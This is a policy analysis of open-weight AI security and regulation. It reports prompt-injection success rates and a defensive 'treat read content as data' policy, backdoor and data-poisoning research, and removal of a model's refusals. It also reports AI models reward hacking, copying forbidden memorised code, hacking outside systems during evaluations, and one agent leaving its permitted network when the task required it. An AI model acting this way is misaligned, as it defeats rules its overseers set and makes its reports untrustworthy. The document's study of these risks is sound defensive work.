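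In November, the AI company Reflection tested 11 open-weight models, including its own, for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It planted one fixed message that posed as the user and asked the agent to do something else first. It then repeated the test with a short policy telling the agent to treat anything it reads as data and to follow only the user's request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against seven of the models, in two sets of tasks.

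| Open-weight model | First set, no policy | First set, with policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
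| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

On this test, a buyer who avoided Chinese models and chose gpt-oss would have had a much less secure agent. The two DeepSeek models also show how much security can change between versions. Reflection had a commercial interest in the result, but it ranked its own model behind five Chinese ones. The policy is free to add, and for nearly every model it changed the completion rate on ordinary tasks by about five percentage points or less.

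The newest figures look much worse for open weights. Gray Swan (2026), the security company that ran the contest, launched a public tracker of AI risks on December 1. Attackers compromised the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The figure for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%, although Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop some of the tracker's other tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

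Kimi K3 resisted nearly all of Reflection's attacks, but its successor, K3.1 Pro, failed most of Gray Swan's tests. The difference between the tests probably explains much of the gap. Reflection used one well-known message, which developers can train a model to ignore, while Gray Swan allowed up to 15 attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance p of succeeding, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.647 for K3.1 Pro, so p is about 6.7%. The same calculation gives about 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon. A single attack would then be roughly 40 times more likely to work on K3.1 Pro than on Gemini 4 Argon, and an attacker who can keep sending emails gets many tries.

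Attackers can also run their own copy of an open-weight model and refine a message until it works, without leaving the record of failed attempts that a closed model's supplier would have. The message may still fail against the organisation's system, which has its own instructions, tools and fine-tuning.

The owner of the weights can also train the model to resist prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a method called PIPETTE, which retrains a model to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on two small models. Attackers who rewrote their messages about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 scenarios that the researchers had picked as weak spots. In one comparison, a model trained on a larger collection of attacks did worse than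 one trained on a smaller collection, probably because the larger one repeated a few tricks in different words.

Organisations that buy a closed model face this problem too. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco attacked 15 closed models over several turns of conversation and succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do, as well as training it. For instance, an agent that reads emails from strangers usually doesn't need permission to make payments.

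### Planted triggers and political slant

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a word or situation that switches on behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show. For example, a model might write sound code unless the prompt contains a particular company's name. Ordinary tests are likely to miss this because the testers don't know which trigger to try.

In 2024 Anthropic researchers planted triggers in their own test models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion weights. An outsider who can get a few hundred documents into the training data might therefore plant a trigger without the developer knowing, in a closed model as well as an open one. Subtle sabotage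 might take more documents, though, because gibberish is a simple behaviour.

There seems to be no public case of a major developer deliberately releasing a model with a trigger. The closest finding came in November 2025, when the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote seriously flawed code in 19% of cases, but in about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's service can't explain the difference. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose, and the difference could be a side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects. R1 dates from January 2025, so current Chinese models may not do the same.

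CAISI has measured political slant more directly. It found that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In a test with more questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of such claims in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

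CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and the US Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The test checked only for Chinese official claims, so it can't reveal other kinds of slant in American models. Still, the difference between languages is hard to explain without some political influence on the training or its data. A motor insurer drafting letters in English can probably ignore this, but a newspaper or a foreign ministry can't. A user who holds the weights can retrain the model, as the American search company Perplexity did with R1 in early 2025.

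Inspecting a model's weights reveals much less than inspecting source code, because nobody can read the purpose of a model's behaviour from trillions of numbers. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for traces of triggers inside a model. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner also works best when a trigger always produces the same output. A clean scan is therefore only weak reassurance, though customers of a closed model can't run the scanner at all because it needs the weights.

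### Models that break their instructions

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. In its October tests, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly copied such code word for word and reached correct answers that way, according to Help Net Security. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by bypassing a rule or the task itself. The firm had also reported closed models using memorised code, but in tests that didn't forbid it, so those results don't show whether closed models would have obeyed the ban.

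Gray Swan's tracker compares open-weight and closed models on reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had rates in double figures, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* reports that two closed models had the highest rates, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. How a developer trains a model seems to affect cheating more than whether it publishes the weights.

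Gray Swan wants these rates to be very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat in ordinary work. An agent that has 50 chances a day and takes 4.1% of them would cheat about twice a day.

Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's closed models, *Anthropic has some alignment problems* mentions three occasions when a Claude model began hacking outside systems during an evaluation. The evaluations tested hacking, some with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would misbehave.

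Closed models may be better at recognising when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 11 closed and six open-weight models pairs of tasks, one the agent should carry out and one it should leave alone. The two groups were almost equally good at carrying out the tasks they should, but the closed models correctly held back 9.4 percentage points more often. The open-weight models tested were older than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

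Gray Swan's tests of Reflection's Beam suggest that an agent is most likely to break a rule when it can't complete its task otherwise. In a hacking exercise that Beam could solve within the permitted network, it stayed there in all five attempts. When the only solution was outside, it left in four out of five. Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but an organisation that tests only tasks solvable within the rules could easily miss the problem.

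### The work that a supplier no longer does

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who compares an open-weight model to a helper that you "get to take home". The organisation must then supervise the model by deciding who can use it, filtering what goes in and out, keeping logs and installing fixes. The logs may contain confidential prompts, so they need as much protection as the original documents.

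An organisation first needs to check that the file is genuine. trackr.live's *GLM-5.2 Is Frontier-Adjacent and Open-Weight. Your Sandbox Config Is the Control Now* advises users to download from a fixed source, check the file's hash and avoid modified versions from unknown uploaders. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and it changes if even one weight changes. A matching hash proves that the copy is the one the developer listed, but not that the developer's original is safe. Files in some older formats can also run hidden code when loaded, so a careful user chooses a format that stores only the weights.

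The software that runs the model needs to be secured as carefully as any other server. An attacker who gets into it can read every prompt without fooling the model. Agents add another risk because they use outside tools and packaged instructions called skills, which can be malicious. Ox Security examined more than half a million software components and found that 44% of the skills it flagged as suspicious told agents to send data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. This risk also exists with closed models.

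A third-party host takes over some of this work, but its set-up can change how the model behaves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured one kind of error in DeepSeek's V4-Flash at 61% on Baidu's service and 42% on Novita's. With only 50 runs on each host, chance could explain part of the difference. An organisation should still test the model on the host it will use.

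Fine-tuned weights need protection because they contain what the organisation taught the model, and sometimes passages from its training documents. They are also easier to steal than the full model. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, so a limit on outgoing traffic might stop a thief in time. A 500-megabyte file of LoRA weights would take four seconds, and the thief could download the open base model it needs. The organisation should encrypt the file, let only a few people and the serving software read it, and log each access. It also has to limit access to the running model, since a rival could train another model on its answers without taking any file.

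### Chinese weights and Chinese services

Running a Chinese model carries different risks from using a Chinese online service, though people often treat them as the same. A weights file can't send data anywhere, because it is a list of numbers and only the software around it can open a connection. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app sends prompts to servers in China.

| | Chinese open-weight model, self-hosted | American open-weight model, self-hosted | Chinese developer's service | American closed service |
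| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the prompts | The organisation | The organisation | A company under Chinese law | A company under American law |
| Who installs fixes | The organisation | The organisation | The developer | The developer |
| Can attackers practise on their own copy? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the weights are public | No, unless someone steals the weights |
| Agreement with Chinese official claims | Higher in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi | Low in CAISI's 2025 test | Higher, and the service may add its own filters | Low in CAISI's 2025 test |

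The first two columns differ only in the last row because most of the security work comes from self-hosting, not the developer's country. A planted trigger is the main exception. A government could press a developer under its jurisdiction to add one, and an agent with internet access could then send data out. Blocking all outgoing connections except the few the agent needs would limit both this danger and the damage from hijacking. Even if the model is harmless, political risk remains because a ban could force an organisation to replace it.

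### One large supplier or many small targets

A break-in at a closed-model supplier can expose many customers at once. In November 2025, for example, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. The data included the names and email addresses of some API customers but not their prompts. Self-hosting avoids this risk but makes each organisation responsible for its own security.

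Suppose 1,000 firms use a supplier with a 1% chance each year of a break-in that exposes all of them. On average, ten firms a year lose data. If they all self-host and each has a 3% chance of a break-in, the average is 30. Self-hosting then triples each firm's risk, but makes it far less likely that all 1,000 lose data in the same year. A regulator responsible for a country's hospitals might therefore prefer self-hosting, while a single hospital should care more about whether its own staff can match the supplier's security team.

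Many users of open weights download them from Hugging Face and run the same few server programs, so an intruder who tampered with either could harm many users at once.

### Checks before adopting a model

A motor insurer that wants to use an open-weight model to flag fraud should first record the model's exact version, source and hash, then test that version with the settings and hardware it plans to use. Developers often compress weights to save memory. Reflection found that two compressed versions of Beam refused harmful requests about as often as the original, but compression may affect other models differently.

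To test for hijacking, the insurer can plant instructions in copies of its own claims files, such as a repair invoice that tells the agent to approve payment. CAISI recommends adapting the attacks to the system and repeating them. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, at 95% confidence), and a new kind of attack could succeed more often. The insurer can't rely on the developer's reputation instead. *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards*, from the security company F5, gives one Qwen model 81 points for resistance to manipulation and GLM-5.2 only 47, although GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's hijacking tests.

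The insurer should also give the agent some tasks that it can't complete without breaking a rule, and read its logs as well as its answers. To look for hidden bias, the insurer can submit the same claim repeatedly, changing only the claimant's name, nationality or language. If the model will write software, the insurer can vary the customer and country in the same way and compare the number of security flaws in the code.

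A model that passes should start with read-only access and no general internet connection. A person should approve payments and accusations of fraud until the insurer has months of results. The insurer should test the model again after each fine-tune, new tool or new version, because any of these changes can invalidate earlier results. It also needs a named person who can install an urgent fix or switch the model off at any hour. If it can't staff that job, using a closed model in a private cloud is probably safer than running an open model on its own server.

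## How could governments limit the danger and keep the benefits?

A company can secure its own copy of a model but can't do anything about the copies that criminals run. Governments can, though no single policy would remove most of the danger. Testing models before release and fixing software faster look the most promising, because both make attacks harder wherever the attacker lives. Banning domestic companies from using Chinese models would do the least to hinder attackers, and it would also harm legitimate users the most.

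| Policy | Whose behaviour it changes | Main cost to legitimate users | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on using Chinese models | Domestic companies and agencies | Higher prices and rebuilt products | The US restricts only some government use |
| Testing before release | Developers | Later releases | Voluntary in the US, and only for closed models; the EU requires it of the most capable models |
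| Chip export controls | Chip sellers, data centres and Chinese developers | Lost sales and licence delays | In force, and tightened in November |
| Action against distillation | Developers that copy closed models | More monitoring and some wrongful bans | Companies act themselves; sanctions proposed |
| Staged release | Developers | A wait of some weeks | Voluntary |
| Stronger defences | Owners of software, DNA suppliers and health services | Taxes and staff time | Scattered programmes and new proposals |
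| Public support for domestic open models | Domestic developers | Taxes | Proposed in the US |

### Bans on Chinese models

The US government has not imposed a general ban, which would stop American companies from running models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, even on their own machines. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from November, describes a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, to name their Chinese models on their websites. Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones only through American hosts.

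Existing restrictions cover the government's own systems. On October 19 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside services built on them, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026). The Pentagon had already banned DeepSeek. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that go further. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten named Chinese developers, or any model substantially derived from theirs.

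Such rules also affect private companies, because a firm that sells one product to the government and supermarkets would have to rebuild it or maintain two versions. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its coding tool Cursor, on Kimi K2.5, so the Senate's rule could keep Composer 2 out of the Pentagon even though Anysphere retrained it. The company now plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

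A general ban on open-weight models would give up far more of the benefits. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

Amodei objects to a ban on the grounds that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The autumn attack on South Korean financial firms supports him, because it involved two Chinese models and an American law about what American companies may install would not have affected it.

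A ban could still serve other aims, such as preventing sabotage or dependence on a rival power. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) make this case in a joint report of November 20. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion replacing. They add that models are harder to trace than network equipment because anyone can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

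The comparison is only partly convincing. The committees write that replacing a model can take months, which is expensive but much quicker than rebuilding a phone network. Uren finds their account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have flaws that ordinary tests miss. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees mainly want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is easier to justify than a general ban, because a hidden flaw in the software that controls a power grid could do far more harm than one in a hotel chatbot.

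### Testing before release

Testing models before release can hinder attackers by keeping dangerous ones off the internet until their developers have made them safer. Amodei wants to require tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models and exempt weaker ones.

The US government chose a voluntary programme. In June, President Trump signed an executive order under which the government can examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, officials told leading companies that the tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too. Sean Cairncross, the national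 cyber director, said that regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because it covers the models that nobody can withdraw. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 ten days after the meeting. But the exemption has a practical argument in its favor: Washington can't compel a company in Beijing to submit a model, and a rule that bound only American open-weight developers would put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

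A broader proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with support from both parties. Developers' duties would grow with their size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

| Developer of a frontier model | Size, counted over three years | Duties added at this level |
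| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk plan; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed outside body assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough |

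The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. Violations could cost $10 million a day. A suspension could stop a developer from publishing weights, but it couldn't retrieve weights already published.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, gives the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. A developer that had offered a model as a service for a month might therefore need a new assessment before publishing its weights. The bill also excludes risks from information that people could get from sources other than AI models. A developer couldn't excuse dangerous answers just by pointing out that a rival's model already gives them, which limits the problem of accumulating marginal risk.

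The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations may be too high for open-weight models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion weights per token, so it would reach the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.03 × 10¹¹)). Moonshot trained the original K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. By this estimate, K3 would fall short even with five times as much text, unless later training made up the difference. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods and distillation reduce the computing needed to build a dangerous model.

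ARI, an American advocacy group, objects that the bill lets developers decide whether a risky model's benefits justify its release, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. The opposite objection is that tests would protect large companies from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics see a danger of regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies end up with rules that keep rivals out. Exempting weaker models would address much of this concern, but it wouldn't help a small company with a very capable model.

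The bill had not become law by late November. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing that month and a possible vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The July version would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk from AI. A revised outline from November 19 would generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

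Foreign developers are the hardest to regulate. The bill covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include Moonshot, but the United States would struggle to collect a fine from a company with little property there. The government can test a foreign model without the developer's help if the developer offers it as a public service before releasing the weights. American and British institutes examined Kimi K3 in the 11 days between its launch and the release of its weights. Defenders got a warning from the results, but no one had the power to delay the release.

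### Which attacker should a test assume?

A model that is harmless in a beginner's hands can be dangerous in an expert's, so a test's result depends on which attacker its designers have in mind. Zhang found that developers often don't state this, and proposes that they write down six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A developer that chose the attacker after seeing the results could pick one against whom the model looked safe. Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for much the same reason.

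An open-weight model might help a student with a laptop and a free weekend very little, because running and modifying it is too hard. The same model might save weeks of work for a ransomware gang that has programmers, rented servers and six months to spend. A developer that tested only the student's case would report a low risk.

Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The student's profile should therefore include a model that doesn't refuse requests from the start.

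Tests have a deeper problem that better profiles don't solve. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A government that demanded proof of safety would block every release, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept. It can reasonably accept less doubt about a model that its developer can't withdraw.

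### Chip export controls

The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Amodei thinks this is the most direct way to stop China from building more powerful models than America's. He says it also reduces misuse by slowing the training of models outside American jurisdiction.

On November 16 the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented chips. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify the end users. American suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. Chips for Singapore, Malaysia,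 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also face new licence requirements, so lawful businesses there may wait longer for equipment. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security.

Congress may restrict chip exports further. Kasanmascheff reports that a proposed Senate amendment to the defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries. A House committee voted 42–2 in January for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences.

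These controls restrict the training of large models much more than the misuse of finished ones, which takes far fewer chips. A user has run Kimi K3 on 16 chips. Anthropic needed about 2,200 hours of chip time to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals, work that 330 chips could do in under seven hours.

Some chips also get past the controls, and China is building substitutes. The Straits Times reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek plans to use more than 160,000 Huawei chips, and Huawei engineers have worked in DeepSeek's offices on the design of future chips, according to Freedom Bunker. A shortage of chips may even encourage open release, because a developer without enough chips to serve its customers can publish the weights and let customers use their own chips.

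Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the controls should secure, and got no clear answer beyond "the larger, the better". For open weights, a natural target is the time defenders need to fix and update most important software. If they need six months and open models are four months behind, two more months would be valuable. Further delay would do less for security, while the cost to chip sellers and their customers would keep growing.

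### Action against distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It has made a similar allegation against Alibaba, which the FBI has also accused of copying Anthropic's technology, according to Hindustan Times. Such copying is hard to detect because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could produce through legitimate use.

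Chinese officials reject the wider campaign against their companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters in November that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology. Alibaba and Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions for the same story. Outsiders can't fully check the allegations because the best evidence is in Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

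Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 24 letter defend distillation as part of a long tradition of building on earlier technology. Like Amodei, they want targeted remedies for unlawful copying. The dispute is mainly about how broad a rule would be. A rule that treated every use of another model's answers as theft would also apply to a bank that trained a small model on answers it had paid for.

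Amodei worries that distillation partly defeats the chip controls because it needs so little computing power. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them. If he is right, stopping distillation would give defenders more time.

It is uncertain how much time a block on distillation would provide, because GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro gained much of their hacking ability from further training. Some of that training may have used other models' answers, but a block might not have prevented those gains.

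So far, companies have done more than governments. In October Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. It also began detecting bulk copying, limiting suspicious accounts and charging for some malicious requests. Anthropic estimates, according to Zhou, that these steps cut the reasoning copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. It acknowledged that they also cost it revenue and could disrupt honest customers, though it puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a supplier with a million honest ones could wrongly flag up to 1,000.

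Congress is considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would penalize foreign companies that copy American models in this way, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. But penalties may not stop releases. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 despite already being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans can supply to it.

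### Staged release and the Concordia AI framework

Developers can limit the danger themselves by releasing a model in steps. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights two weeks after launch. Honest users had to wait only those two weeks, but the delay helped mostly with problems that defenders could fix quickly.

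In November Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for such decisions, the one by Tse and colleagues. It asks developers to consider four things together:

- Deployment environment: where and under what supervision people will use the model.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm with it, from criminals to honest users who make mistakes.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do after a skilled and well-funded team has modified it.
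- Societal resilience: how well society can prevent attacks and recover from them.

A release is unacceptable when the risk from the first three exceeds the fourth, which is the risk that society can absorb. Publishing weights makes the environment less controlled and widens the range of possible attackers, so the framework sets a stricter limit on ability for open-weight models than for closed ones. A model that can build browser exploits might be acceptable as a service with identity checks but not as a download.

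The fourth dimension makes timing important. The same weights could be too dangerous to release in April but acceptable in October if hospitals and software companies have repaired their systems in between. Allowing time for these repairs is a better reason for delay than giving a developer more time to think, so the length of a waiting period should probably depend on how far the repairs have gone.

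The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models in full. Yellow-zone models need a restricted or staged release, for example to approved researchers. Developers should suspend the release of red-zone models. If people discover only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the remaining options, such as better defences and checks by the websites that distribute models, are outside the developer's control.

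A leading Chinese developer helped write rules that could stop its own releases, which is encouraging. But the framework is voluntary and relies on an overall judgement instead of a formula, so a developer under commercial pressure can judge generously. It also recommends only light measures for models well behind the best closed ones, which could become a loophole because such models may still be able to do serious harm. The framework's fixed "red lines" for hacking and biological weapons should prevent this, provided someone other than the developer checks whether models cross them.

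A government could make staged release a legal requirement by setting a minimum period between a capable model's launch and the publication of its weights, and by requiring early access for defenders. Neither the White House programme nor the published summary of the FRONTIER Act includes such a period.

### Strengthening defences outside the model

Better defences protect against attackers whether they use open models, closed models or no AI at all. They also protect against misuse of weights that are already public, which no rule about release can do. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that institutions must adapt to a world where powerful AI tools are widely available, because restrictions won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting them.

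To protect software, governments could pay the volunteers who maintain widely used programs, give security teams early access to new models, and help hospitals and small towns install updates. Small improvements in how reliably updates are installed can make a large difference. If a company has 100 machines, raising each one's chance of getting a fix in time from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all 100 get it in time from about 37% to about 90%.

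For biology, the equivalent measures are DNA order screening, outbreak detection and stocks of treatments. These are slower than a software patch, so better defences are a weaker argument for openness in biology than in hacking.

These measures place few restrictions on legitimate users, but they cost money and can be slow. The two House committees include sharing threat information and strengthening defences among their recommendations. Such work is politically awkward because its successes, such as an attack that failed because a hospital had updated its servers, go unnoticed. A ban is more visible, and a minister can announce it in a day.

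### Public support for domestic open models

American companies choose Chinese models largely because of their price and quality, so a government could offer them a better alternative. According to Mint, the House committees propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared tests and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access amounts to licensed distillation. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in Congress, has the same general aim. The July 24 letter asked for similar help with computing and datasets. Uren considers a domestic alternative the best of the committees' ideas, because companies will otherwise keep turning to China.

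Private companies are already investing in this. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, the developer of Beam, and Amazon has released Ergo. A government should therefore ask what its subsidy would add. The case for a subsidy is strongest for work that companies are slow to fund, such as public tests of security, carefully filtered training data and models for languages with few speakers.

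Such support would reduce dependence on China, but it would not by itself make open weights safer. A criminal can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and a stronger American model would be a better tool for crime. But public funding gives a government influence over the developers it supports, which it lacks over Moonshot or Z.ai. The government could supply computing power only to developers that filter dangerous material from their training data, test a deliberately modified version of each model, and give defenders a head start.

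### How Europe and China treat open models

The EU's AI Act treats open models leniently until they become very capable. The developer of a general-purpose model released under a free and open licence is exempt from some documentation duties, but must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must evaluate them, test whether they can be made to produce harmful outputs, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

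The European threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would reach it after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Moonshot used for K2. The EU's rules would therefore probably cover K3, while the American bill might not.

Tse and colleagues explain that a company can become the legal provider of a model it modifies if the changes significantly alter the model's abilities or risks. A motor insurer that fine-tunes a model to assess claims would probably not become the provider. Someone who restored a dangerous ability might, though a criminal would ignore a provider's legal duties. Nobody has settled who is responsible when a stranger modifies published weights and causes harm.

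Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. This gives Europe more formal power over open-weight developers than the United States has. But the Commission can't remove copies from European computers, and a developer that leaves the European market can keep publishing elsewhere.

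China promotes open models but also worries about their risks. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China report that China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and cheap computing help developers bear heavy losses. The committees regard this as a plan to make other countries dependent. China's national cybersecurity standards committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of a downloaded model.

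Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Together with the commerce ministry's proposed ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, this suggests that China might restrict some releases for its own reasons. Doing so would keep Chinese weights from foreign criminals more effectively than any American ban on their use, but it would also leave foreign companies that depend on those models without new versions.

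### Can one country's rules work?

A purely national ban on publishing weights would not work, because a government cannot recall a published model or stop a developer it has no power over. If the US government had blocked every American open-weight release in 2026, criminals could still have downloaded GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ban would have deprived American companies of domestic alternatives to those models while barely hindering attackers.

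It is weaker against rules that target what developers depend on. Perhaps ten companies, mostly in the United States, China and France, can currently publish a model near the frontier. All of them need many advanced chips, and most need customers abroad. Moonshot's licence terms for K3, for example, suggest that it expects revenue from cloud companies. Governments could allow cloud companies to host a capable model only after an independent test. Private users could still download an untested model, but its developer would lose some of its best customers.

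Developers' dependence on chips gives governments less leverage as Huawei improves, and market pressure works poorly on a developer with state funding and a large home market. The small number of developers also helps less than it seems to, because a single release makes an ability public. Suppose ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of holding it back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 35%.

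Amodei concedes that, to be effective, testing would have to be global and include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. The same reasoning applies to attacks on banks and power grids, though less strongly, since states also want hacking tools. If Chinese authorities joined tests like the one the American and British governments ran on Kimi K3, they could tell the developer to wait, which the other two governments could not do.
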